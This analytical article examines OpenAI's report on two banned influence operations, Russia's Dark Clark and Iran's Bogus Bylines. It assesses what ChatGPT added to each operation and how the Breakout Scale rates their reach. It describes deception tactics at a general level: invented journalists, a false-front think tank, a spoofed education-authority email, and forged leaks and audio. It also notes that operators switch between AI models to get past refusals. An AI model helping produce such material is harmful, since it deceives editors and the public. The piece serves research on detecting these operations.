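# OpenAI's assessment of what ChatGPT added to the Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines influence operations

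## What OpenAI reported and how it measures reach

Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines are covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. The main source on both is *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published on 8 October 2026 after banning the accounts involved. A "false front" is an invented person or organisation used to present an operation's messages as independent, such as a fictitious journalist or a research institute whose real owners are hidden.

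Dark Clark's operators worked from Russia, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and at times to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They operated behind a fake think tank, the Social Research Center. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the center had an invented leader, Mia Clark, and real Latin American employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Bogus Bylines' operators worked from Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they placed nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen online outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. They also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little response.

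### The wording of the two claims

Two claims about these cases are worded differently from the OpenAI statements that reporters quote. One is that AI added scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial polish to campaigns of a kind that existed before AI. The other is that the operations penetrated further than any OpenAI had disrupted in about two years.

Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as writing that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI "to make some of the workflows easier". This supports the claim that AI saved labour, but not that it increased the operations' scale or improved their fluency or polish. The evidence for fluency is the opinion of an outside expert, Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026),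 he said that AI helped the Iranians produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic", which an Iranian operation would have struggled with far more a few years ago. He said this only of Bogus Bylines. In his view, the Russians were using AI as a shortcut to do less work.

There is some evidence that ChatGPT added polish, since the Iranian operators had it improve long articles before they pitched them to editors. The claim that it added scale has the least support. The count of nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026 includes republished pieces and comes to six or seven a month, or about one a month for each invented journalist. A small team could write that many by hand, though a photo caption in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) referred to propaganda "on a mass scale".

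OpenAI's firmest statement about reach is its rating of Dark Clark as Category 5 of six on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this is the first operation at that level that the company has disrupted since it began reporting. "Widest-reaching" is NPR's paraphrase, which it applied only to Dark Clark because a political figure had responded in public. Johnson went further, describing both operations as "significantly more successful in breaking through to mainstream audiences" when few campaigns rise above Category 1 or 2. That wording is also a reporter's, not OpenAI's. OpenAI itself called the Social Research Center "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted in two and a half years,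 but this describes how elaborate the deception was, not how many people it reached.

The case for Bogus Bylines is weaker. OpenAI rated its articles Category 4 and its comments Category 2, and none of these reporters quotes the company as calling that a record. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also said that, among the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This could explain the wider reach even if ChatGPT played no part in it.

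### How an AI company comes to see an operation

OpenAI sees the requests that users type into ChatGPT and the text or images that come back, an earlier stage than the accounts and posts that a social media company sees. Its investigators then search the open web for matching material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which appeared six weeks before the October announcement, illustrates this procedure. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and connected through VPNs (software that disguises a user's location) because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They asked for comments, mostly in English, with any linguistic trace of Russian removed. Investigators found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Many promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel.

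OpenAI then examined material that ChatGPT had not produced. It sampled 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggested machine translation. A handful of promotional posts had led investigators to a false institution, most of which was built without OpenAI's models.

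In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, OpenAI credited years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and open-source researchers with making its own investigations possible. Meta, in turn, disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing what OpenAI had shared about the Burke Institute case, as Brandt notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies have "unique insight" into such activity and should report on it routinely.

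Prompts can reveal things that public posts would not. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports on their work for a superior. These reports covered wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, and OpenAI concluded from them that the group probably controlled the centre. Its evidence on who employed the operators is weaker. Johnson reports that they asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary company Wagner, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. But people also ask about rivals and organisations in the news, and OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor.

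From ChatGPT accounts alone, OpenAI cannot see what operators write by hand or with another company's model, or detect operations that never use ChatGPT. Operators also exaggerate. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Evidence of reach therefore has to come from outside the accounts. A "first" in OpenAI's records is a first among the operations that OpenAI has caught, so it is weak evidence about influence operations in general.

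### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo (2020) proposed the measure in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In a Brookings video interview about it, *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, he appears as director of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. He later moved to OpenAI, which by October 2025 was presenting him as its Principal Investigator. OpenAI therefore rates its cases on a scale that its own investigator devised, which should help consistency across reports but means that its ratings are not outside opinions.

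Researchers look for an operation's insertion points, then for its breakout moments, and assign the operation to one of six categories. An insertion point is where the operation first plants its material, which can be a community on one platform, a set of communities on several, or a single person who receives an email. A breakout moment occurs when someone outside the operation spreads the material from there into a new community.

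| Category | Condition | Examples from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A Polish operation on Twitter in 2017 that generated 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell back to zero within a couple of hours |
| 2 | One platform with breakout, or many platforms without | A 2019 campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency that drew some real users on Instagram; the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon, on three platforms, where only its own accounts reacted |
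| 3 | Several platforms and several breakouts, but no mainstream media | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press reported them |
| 4 | Mainstream media report or embed the material | Iran's Endless Mayfly, whose false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or similar figure amplifies the message | The musician Roger Waters calling the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, "fake" |
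| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chairwoman resigned |

An operation's category can rise or fall over time. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm", went from little organic breakout in 2014 to policy impact in late 2016, then fell back to limited breakout on a single platform by October 2019. Operations usually stay in Category 3 only briefly, because a story that spreads by itself on several platforms soon attracts journalists.

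Nimmo counts a breakout whether its tone is positive, negative or neutral, because even a debunking can introduce an operation to people who had never heard of it. Fact-checks and official denials can therefore raise an operation's rating, and Dark Clark provoked several of them.

Other rules leave more to judgement. Nimmo defines traditional media as outlets whose main function is not online production, such as newspapers and broadcasters, and requires the material to appear in their main form of publication. Read strictly, this excludes web-only magazines, and OpenAI described the publishers of the Bogus Bylines articles as online outlets. A pitched article counts as a breakout if an editor accepts it. A post on a site where anyone can publish is an insertion point, as when one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff,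 NPR notes, do not review such posts beforehand. At the top of the scale, "some other form of concrete action" could cover a minister's resignation or, on a generous reading, a school event.

OpenAI describes the middle of the scale differently from the 2020 text. It put the Burke Institute campaign at "the lower end of Category Three", which it described as multiple platforms "with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Nimmo requires multiple breakouts and does not divide categories into upper and lower ends, so a campaign that OpenAI calls a low 3 might be a 2 under the original definition. If OpenAI was this generous with earlier cases, the gap between them and Dark Clark is larger than the difference in their ratings. In press summaries, Johnson loosely calls it an impact scale, under a headline about "severity", while Brandt more accurately describes it as a framework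 for characterising reach.

### Engagement, reach and persuasion

The Breakout Scale measures only reach, which is how far material spreads across platforms, media and public figures. It does not measure engagement (visible reactions to a post, such as likes, replies, shares and views) or persuasion (a change in what people think or do).

Nimmo left engagement out because it is hard to measure reliably. News outlets had reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content between January 2015 and August 2017. That figure excluded Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and did not account for fake accounts inflating the traffic or for how often each person saw the content. Adding up the platforms would not have solved the problem, because more of the agency's nine million tweets were in Russian than in English.

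Persuasion is even harder to measure. The traditional method is to poll the target audience before, during and after a campaign, which outsiders who discover an operation halfway through cannot do. Comments under a post show only the views of people who commented. Operations also usually address large subjects, such as a war or an election, on which many other things influence opinion. Nimmo concluded that researchers cannot practically measure changes in opinion while an operation is live, so he built the scale on the more modest premise that a message must reach a community before it can change minds there. A high category therefore indicates only potential impact, since a policymaker may repeat an operation's message in a debate and see everyone reject it.

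The three measures can differ widely. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, and encouraged one side to bring firearms. Nimmo puts this in Category 6, yet fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest and an estimated 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Bogus Bylines shows a similar gap at a lower level. One outlet that ran its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, by Antoniuk's account, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. It is not known how many of those followers read an Iranian article, let alone believed it.

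Some operations do not aim for wide reach. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues against relying on the scale alone for this reason, and cites an April 2025 call by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, for frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration". Dark Clark's operators did some of this relationship building when they recruited researchers in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith. Such a network may be quite valuable to its owners before any of its output reaches a newspaper, but none of the scale's six categories would account for it.

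## What the banned accounts used ChatGPT for

The operators' requests to ChatGPT are better evidence of how much it contributed than the operations' places on the Breakout Scale, which do not indicate this. Dark Clark's operators used it mainly for paperwork, while those behind Bogus Bylines used it mainly to prepare text for publication. OpenAI's October report lists internal reporting first among the activities of Dark Clark, the Russian operation, and last among those of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian one, which matches this difference.

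### Dark Clark's reports to a superior

Dark Clark's operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian, through VPNs, and appeared to be in Russia, according to Antoniuk. They mainly wanted help with reports to a superior, whose identity OpenAI does not know. Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. NPR adds that they generated some fake material, but that this was a minority of the workload.

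ChatGPT's only known contribution to much of Dark Clark's activity was writing it up afterwards. This seems to be true even of the operation's most successful episode. The operators said that in May 2026 they used an email address that appeared to belong to the education authority for Lima, Peru, to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They also said that some schools complied and sent back photographs (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Press coverage of the events then drew a response from a politician.

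Neither Lautman nor Bot Mutiny describes ChatGPT writing the emails. Faking a sender's address and writing an official-sounding instruction do not require a language model, although Russian speakers would have needed good Spanish to write to Peruvian schools. Lautman lists translating and editing among the operators' uses of ChatGPT but does not specify the materials, which may have included the emails. OpenAI certainly had the operators' description of the trick, which it could compare with press reports.

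### The Social Research Center

The internal reports also described how the operators used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers for their false front, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI's conclusion that the operators controlled the Social Research Center is reasonable, since an ordinary employee or an outside observer would have had little reason to decide wages and dismissals. Johnson calls Clark a "fake AI persona", but Antoniuk mentions only a fabricated identity, so it is unclear whether AI helped invent Clark. None of these reporters suggests that a chatbot dealt with the staff.

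The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Lautman reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through it. Most of the content appears to have been original work by the unwitting local staff, whereas the International Burke Institute, the false front that OpenAI had exposed in August, relied on copied articles.

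This division of labour weakens the case that AI made Dark Clark possible. A language model could have done almost all the work of writing dozens of research articles, but the operators paid people to do it. Local researchers could interview experts and gave the centre a real presence in the region, which generated text alone would not have provided. OpenAI compared the centre with a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet.

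It is less clear how articles about India served a campaign against Ukraine. Johnson describes the centre as a means of seeding propaganda in news reporting, but gives no example of an article that did so. The research may have been a cover to build a reputation the operators could use later, or it may have been a separate project for the same superior. Either way, the centre's output is poor evidence of what ChatGPT added, because people wrote most of it.

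### Fake documents and audio

ChatGPT contributed more directly to Dark Clark's fabrications. Antoniuk reports that the operators used it to write forged documents, which were meant to pass as leaks, and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online. Johnson describes two of the recordings the group spread. In one set of clips, a voice presented as the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, released during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off La Paz's water.

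Such a recording needs a voice as well as a script, and the voice could have come from an actor or from voice-generating software. Johnson writes that the group "generated" the clips of the consul but does not name the tool. ChatGPT's known role is therefore smaller than the phrase "AI-generated audio" suggests.

ChatGPT may still have been useful. A forged document has to match the style of its supposed source, and a recording of a Bolivian water worker has to sound like one, which is hard to achieve when writing in a foreign language. If the operators had no native Spanish speaker who knew about the operation, and could not ask the centre's researchers without revealing themselves, a chatbot would have been a convenient substitute. ChatGPT plausibly made the Russian operation's Spanish more fluent, though this was a small part of what the operators used it for.

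### The possible link to Politology

OpenAI found signs of a connection between Dark Clark and Politology, also known as La Compania, but did not attribute the operation to a specific organisation. Politology is a network that reportedly continued Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence work after his reported death in August 2023. Prigozhin was a businessman who led Wagner and financed the Internet Research Agency.

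One sign is that the operators asked ChatGPT many questions about Politology. Another, which Lautman describes, is that they claimed credit in their reports for activities that others had already linked to the network. These included a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had spent heavily on Cartier dog collars, and graffiti in Buenos Aires that attacked him.

These claims would almost settle the matter if the operators had not also taken credit for events they did not cause. A rival group or a contractor that followed Politology closely, and padded its reports with Politology's successes, would have asked the same questions and made the same claims. But a superior inside Politology would probably have known who was behind the dog-collar story, so lying about it would have been risky. The claims are therefore easier to explain if they were true, or if the superior worked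 somewhere else. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both sets of activities.

If Dark Clark belonged to Politology's network, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) was probably directing it. In February 2026, the investigative journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners published an investigation based on leaked internal documents. According to Lautman's summary, the documents showed that the SVR had taken over Politology and continued its operations in Africa and Latin America. The reporters identified more than 60 Russian operatives who recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with political figures.

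The similar methods and region make this plausible, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, told NPR that "Russians are constantly engaging in these sorts of active measures", a term for covert political interference. Several Russian groups could have hired unwitting local staff and planted stories in Latin America.

Politology paid for AI. In July 2026 the research group INPACT, in its All Eyes on Wagner project, reported invoices for subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tied to a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic. Lautman notes that this investigation did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

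### How Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT

The Iranian operators wrote mainly in Persian and also used VPNs. In their case, data from social media companies supports OpenAI's conclusion about location. One of the seven invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be "an American freelance writer" and had accounts on several platforms that display information about an account's origin. According to an Agence France-Presse report published by Al-Monitor, screenshots provided by OpenAI show that X listed the Hoskins account as connected through a "West Asia android app" and that Instagram placed its account in Iran. An editor who looked up Hoskins could have seen this information, however good the English in the articles was.

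The operators used ChatGPT to refine long English-language articles, mostly about the US-Iran war, and then to draft emails offering them to editors under the names of invented journalists, each supposedly from a Western country. Editors could judge these strangers by the email and the article, both of which ChatGPT had written or improved. The operation's success depended far more on the editors' judgement than on the reactions of social media users.

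How much of each article came from ChatGPT is less clear. Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny describe its use as improving and refining, which implies that the operators already had drafts. Someone may have written these in English, or translated them from Persian with other software. The pace of publication is little evidence either. Articles became more frequent after the war broke out in 2026, but a war gives propagandists more to write about and editors more reason to accept articles about it, whether or not the writers use AI.

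The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments on political and geopolitical topics, in English and Persian. They wrote their prompts in Persian, so they did not need help to sound natural in that language. They must have used ChatGPT for the Persian comments for speed, volume or variety.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial operator hired to run an influence campaign, but could not identify the operator. Internal reports would suit a contractor, who has to show a client results, but they are not distinctive, since Dark Clark's Russian operators also used ChatGPT to write them. A commercial operator could still have a government client, so the Iranian state's role remains an open question.

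### The tasks and the four claimed contributions

Scale, efficiency, fluency and polish are often credited to AI in these cases and are easy to confuse. Scale means producing more material, and efficiency means producing the same material with less labour. Fluency means sounding natural in a language, particularly a foreign one, and polish means better organisation and editing. The table shows how each known task relates to these four. The entries are judgements based on the nature of the task, not measurements.

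| Operation and task | Who saw the result | Scale | Efficiency | Fluency | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark: reports to a superior | Office work | No | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Dark Clark: questions about Politology and Wagner | Office work | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Dark Clark: translating and editing materials | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Dark Clark: fake leaked documents and audio scripts | The public | No | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
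| Bogus Bylines: refining long articles | The public | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bogus Bylines: pitches to editors | Editors | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bogus Bylines: batches of comments | The public | Yes | Yes | In English only | No |
| Bogus Bylines: internal reports | Office work | No | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |

ChatGPT plausibly made almost every task more efficient, which agrees with OpenAI's view that AI made "some of the workflows easier". But much of the work it saved was clerical, such as writing reports to superiors. Faster reporting could affect the public only by leaving the operators more time for propaganda, and it is not known how much time they saved or what they did with it.

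Scale was clearly a benefit only for the comments, which were the least successful part of either operation. The case that fluency and polish helped is strongest for the articles and pitches, where the quality of the writing could decide whether an editor accepted a piece. The benefits that mattered most to readers were therefore concentrated in Bogus Bylines, although OpenAI rated Dark Clark higher for reach.

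### Linvill's distinction between the operations

OpenAI's remark about easier workflows applies to both operations, but Linvill distinguished between them more sharply. He thought the Russians were using AI to save themselves work, as many people do, and that it "helped get them caught". He told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranians "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because its language helped them get past the editors of legitimate outlets.

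His judgement of the Russians fits the evidence well. Most of their work in ChatGPT was reporting, and taking that shortcut gave OpenAI an account of their staff, their pay and the episodes they claimed to have caused, including some that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI would have learned none of this from those reports if the operators had typed them on an office computer. ChatGPT may even have done the operators more harm than good, since using it saved some clerical work but exposed the Social Research Center. The fabricated documents and scripts are the main exception to his description, as they may have required better Spanish than the operators had.

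The assessment of the Iranians is harder to test. Linvill, who studies such campaigns, reasonably infers how authentic the language seemed from its publication in legitimate outlets. But editors also accept articles because they are free, timely or in line with an outlet's politics, and some of the articles appeared in places where no editor selected them. A post in the community section of Daily Kos, for example, doesn't show whether the prose could have persuaded an editor.

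A fairer test would compare the drafts that the operators gave ChatGPT with the versions that editors published. Linvill's case would be strong if the drafts were clumsy and the model rewrote them thoroughly, but if they were already competent, the model did something closer to ordinary copy-editing. The comparison would show what ChatGPT changed, though not whether editors would have rejected the originals.

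### Work that OpenAI could not see

Several of these uncertainties arise because OpenAI's records cover only its own tools. NPR describes fake material as a minority of the Russians' workload, but this can refer only to work that OpenAI could observe. The operators may have made other forgeries by hand or with another model. Operators who expect one chatbot to refuse a request have a reason to try another, so the most deceptive tasks may be the most likely to be missing from OpenAI's records.

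Other cases show that this is a practical concern. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information). They also asked it to research further automation through DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Anthropic exposed an influence operation linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. The Politology invoices, for two companies' chatbots, suggest that at least one Russian network routinely uses more than one company's models.

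The gaps could hide work done with other models, which would make AI as a whole more important to these operations than the ChatGPT accounts indicate, or work done by hand, which would make it less important. There is solid evidence of work by hand in Dark Clark, where local researchers wrote most of what its think tank published. For Bogus Bylines, the largest unknown is who or what wrote the first drafts.

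## How far the material travelled outside ChatGPT

OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the Bogus Bylines articles Category 4 and the Bogus Bylines comments Category 2. These ratings depend on public traces of the operations, such as press stories, official denials and reactions to social media posts. Some traces are much easier to connect to the banned accounts than others. An article signed by a journalist the Iranian operators invented is plainly theirs. A Peruvian news story about a school event gives no sign of Russian involvement, and the main reason to suspect any is that the operators claimed it in reports they wrote with ChatGPT.

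### The school events in Peru

Dark Clark's rating seems to be based mainly on this episode. The political figure's response to it made the operation stand out in NPR's account. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence from outside the ChatGPT accounts | What rests on the operators' word |
|---|---|---|
| In May 2026 the operators email schools from an address that appears to belong to Lima's Regional Directorate of Education | None reported | That they sent the emails, and what the emails contained |
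| Schools hold events about Ukraine that feature Stepan Bandera | The Peruvian outlet Extra reported one such event | That several schools complied, that the emails were the reason, and that schools sent back photographs |
| The Peruvian and Polish press cover the events | OpenAI found matching stories in both countries | That the operators got the stories published |
| A Polish member of the European Parliament reacts | The reaction appeared in the press | That the operators' work led to it |

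The later steps are better documented than the earlier ones, but the operators' own part lies mostly in the earlier ones. There is little doubt that a school held an event featuring Bandera, but it is uncertain whether a Russian email caused it. A school that had kept the email could settle the question, and the education directorate might know if a head teacher had called to check. NPR, Johnson and Antoniuk quote neither a school nor the directorate.

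The operators might instead have read about the event and claimed it as their own. OpenAI warned that they took credit for other events they had not caused, and Lautman adds that some of their reports exaggerated their successes. A matching news story does not rule out a false claim, since the operators could have based the claim on that story. The dates of the operators' requests would be more useful. OpenAI can presumably see them, but none of these reporters gives them. If the operators described the emails before the first press story appeared, that would be hard to explain unless they had sent them.

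The operators' version is still more likely. A school in Lima has little reason of its own to hold an event about a Ukrainian nationalist from the Second World War, and an instruction from the education authority would explain why one did. OpenAI evidently accepted the claim, since it itself called the episode a "Russian fake". There is less evidence that several schools complied. NPR cites Extra's report for only one event, and only the operators' reports mention the photographs.

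The operators' claim about the press is weaker. According to Lautman, they said they had got the stories published. OpenAI confirmed only that the stories appeared. A row about Bandera at a school is newsworthy without promotion, so journalists could have found it themselves. They could also have followed up a tip or accepted money to write about it. How the stories came to be published affects the rating, because a story that an editor chose to run counts as a breakout, while one that the operators paid for is closer to an insertion point.

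The Polish article that NPR cites appeared on Myśl Polska's website on 2 July 2026, at least a month after the emails. Its title presents Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as continuing Bandera's work. Myśl Polska was probably already hostile to Ukraine's government, since it made this argument in connection with a school event in Peru. If the rest of the Polish coverage was similar, the story mostly reached people who were inclined to believe it, which is easier than getting into the general press.

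Accounts of the politician's reaction also differ. NPR reports that the Polish article prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. According to Bot Mutiny, some of the stories included the reaction. In that case, a journalist may have asked the politician for comment, which would make the remark part of the press coverage rather than a further sign that the story was spreading.

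### Fact-checks and denials in Ecuador and Bolivia

The other public evidence of Dark Clark comes from responses to false stories. According to Johnson, Lupa Media reported in March 2026 on a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul also targeted Ecuador. Bolivia's government issued an official denial after the fake recording about La Paz's water supply.

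It is less clear what officials in Ecuador denied. Johnson links to a post on X from an account in the name of Gilda Alcívar as an example of a denial by Latin American government officials, but does not say which story the post answered. The headline of a Ukrainian news item, BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, adds schools in Ecuador to the operation's targets, but none of the other reports mentions them. The item also attributes the campaign outright to the Politology network, which OpenAI did not do, so its headline is weak evidence that the operators repeated the Peruvian trick in Ecuador.

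The recordings may be easier than the school events to tie to the banned accounts. If the audio scripts that the operators wrote with ChatGPT included those for the consul and the water-company employee, OpenAI could have compared the scripts with the recordings. That would be much better evidence than a boast to a superior. Johnson mentions no script for the TikTok video and writes only that the fact-checks and denials "appear to be" responses to Dark Clark's propaganda.

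Fact-checks and denials are weak evidence of how many people encountered a story. Johnson suggests that they tend to come when a narrative has grown so big that the authorities must deny it, but fact-checkers also choose stories because they could do harm, and a government facing street protests has good reason to deny a rumour about the capital's water while few people have heard it. The Bolivian denial shows that officials knew of the recording and thought it worth answering. None of these reporters gives view counts for the video or the recordings. By contrast, when OpenAI rated the Burke Institute campaign in August, it cited low view counts and Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

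On the Breakout Scale, Lupa Media's report would support Category 4 even though it debunked the claim. The Bolivian government's denial could count as the amplification that Category 5 requires, because denying a rumour repeats it to people who had not heard it. But an official statement is different from a public figure taking up a cause, and NPR's account of why Dark Clark stood out mentions only a political figure's response. The denial would not support Category 6, because it did not change policy.

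### How much weight one politician's reaction can bear

A single public figure is enough for Category 5, whatever the size of that person's audience. Nimmo's example was Roger Waters, who was known around the world. The Polish politician, whom neither NPR nor Bot Mutiny names, is one of 720 members of the European Parliament.

The politician may also have needed little persuading. Many people in Poland revile Bandera, so a far-right Polish politician could have proposed the same ban after any news about Bandera's admirers, not just the Peruvian story. Tensions between Ukrainians and Poles long predated the emails, and OpenAI allowed for their influence when it wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" them.

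Dark Clark aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but the response that set it apart came from a European politician. The operators claimed the Polish stories as their own, so they may have wanted a Polish audience too. Even so, the politician reportedly suggested an entry ban, which had no bearing on what Peruvians should think of Ukraine. If a government had adopted the ban because of the story, the case for Category 6 would have been strong, but none of these accounts reports that any government did.

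Without the politician's remark, Dark Clark would probably drop to Category 4, the same rating as the Iranian articles, unless OpenAI also counted the Bolivian denial as a response from a public figure. If the operators never sent the emails, the Peruvian episode would no longer count, and the rating would depend on Ecuador and Bolivia alone. Dark Clark's status as OpenAI's first Category 5 case therefore depends heavily on that remark and on the honesty of operators known to have lied about other events.

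The episode is still notable if the operators told the truth. They used a false email address to get at least one school to stage the event they wanted, and within about two months the story had reached a politician on another continent, without a large network of fake social media accounts. It is a good example of how few resources it can take to spread a story that draws on an existing grievance.

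The material's spread is not evidence that it persuaded anyone. Neither OpenAI nor any of the reporters measured whether either operation changed opinions. Nobody appears to have polled Peruvian parents or Polish voters about Ukraine, and there is no comparable information about readers of the Iranian articles.

### Where the Bogus Bylines articles appeared

The Iranian articles are easier to check because each carried one of the seven invented names. About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters have identified several.

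Middle East Monitor, a UK-based site, published more of the articles than any other known outlet. NBC News, whose count NPR cites, found at least 21 there by four of the invented authors, about a fifth of the total. This suggests that the operators returned to an outlet once it had accepted their work. It also means that they had to persuade fewer editors than there were articles.

*Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026) describes a column about the cost of the Iran war in the Port St. Joe Star, a tiny weekly newspaper in Florida. The Ukrainian-language piece appears to relay reporting by The Washington Post. The newspaper ran the column in September 2026 under the name Ervin Hoskins, with a portrait that OpenAI's online verification tool identified as made with the company's own image software.

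The Star got the column from PeaceVoice, not from Hoskins. PeaceVoice is a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had been sending the paper material for years. The Star's publisher, David Adlerstein, said he usually did not run PeaceVoice columns because the area is strongly Republican, but he made an exception because this one seemed thoughtful and did not harshly attack President Trump. He saw no need to check the author's identity because he already had a relationship with PeaceVoice.

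Two organisations therefore accepted the column, but the second relied on the first. A republished article can add to the count of outlets without anyone checking its author again, which may explain why the reported figures differ. Сизов gives at least 20, while Johnson quotes OpenAI's "roughly a dozen online outlets around the world". OpenAI's figure is safer to use, though a higher count is possible if it includes more of the publications that republished articles from others.

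Unlike most of the known Bogus Bylines outlets, the Star, a weekly newspaper, meets even a strict reading of Nimmo's definition of mainstream media if the column appeared in its printed edition. The Category 4 rating would then hold even though the Star serves a county of about 15,000 people, because the scale does not distinguish a small local paper from Reuters.

Daily Kos provides weaker support because Hoskins posted in its unreviewed community section. Such a post is only an insertion point unless other users or the site's editors spread it. None of the reports includes a count of how many of the almost 100 articles appeared in places like this, so the number that an editor accepted is unknown.

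### Followers and readers

Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, and Сизов adds that Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor together have more than three million. These figures measure the outlets' potential audience on Facebook, not how many people saw the Iranian articles.

An outlet's follower count can be much larger than the number of people who read one of its articles. A follower is an account that at some point chose to receive the outlet's posts. Some of these accounts are inactive, and one person may follow several outlets, so adding the outlets' totals counts that person more than once. Followers can see an article on the outlet's page only if the outlet posts a link to it, and Facebook shows any given post to only some of them. Most people who see a headline do not open the article. In an invented example, if an outlet with two million followers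 posted a link, Facebook showed it to one follower in fifty, and one in fifty of those people opened it, the article would get 800 readers from that post.

The count could also be too low, since people can reach articles through search engines, newsletters and the outlet's own front page without following it on Facebook. Page-view records would give a better estimate. The outlets presumably have them, but none of the reports includes any. The only visible evidence, the scarcity of comments and reactions, suggests a small audience.

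An article's influence may depend as much on who reads it as on how many people do. Middle East Monitor presents itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, and many of its readers probably opposed the American war in Iran before they saw an article by an invented journalist. The Port St. Joe Star has far fewer readers, but more of them probably supported the war, so a column there on its costs to Americans had more people to persuade. Adlerstein chose the column because he thought its moderate tone would suit readers who would have disliked an attack on Trump. It is not known whether it affected any of them.

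### How the outlets responded

When NPR published its report on 8 October, Middle East Monitor had taken down the invented authors' pages but had not answered a request for comment. The Hoskins posts were still on Daily Kos. The site told NPR that its community section was separate from its staff's work, though its rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not". According to Сизов, both outlets had said by 12 October they had removed the articles and were reviewing their procedures.

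PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI-written submissions. Its founding director, Tom Hastings, said it tightened the policy after OpenAI got in touch. But an Iranian operator who wrote a column without AI and signed it with an invented American name would have complied with the ban and still deceived the editor. Checking that Hoskins existed would have exposed the false byline whether or not AI wrote the column.

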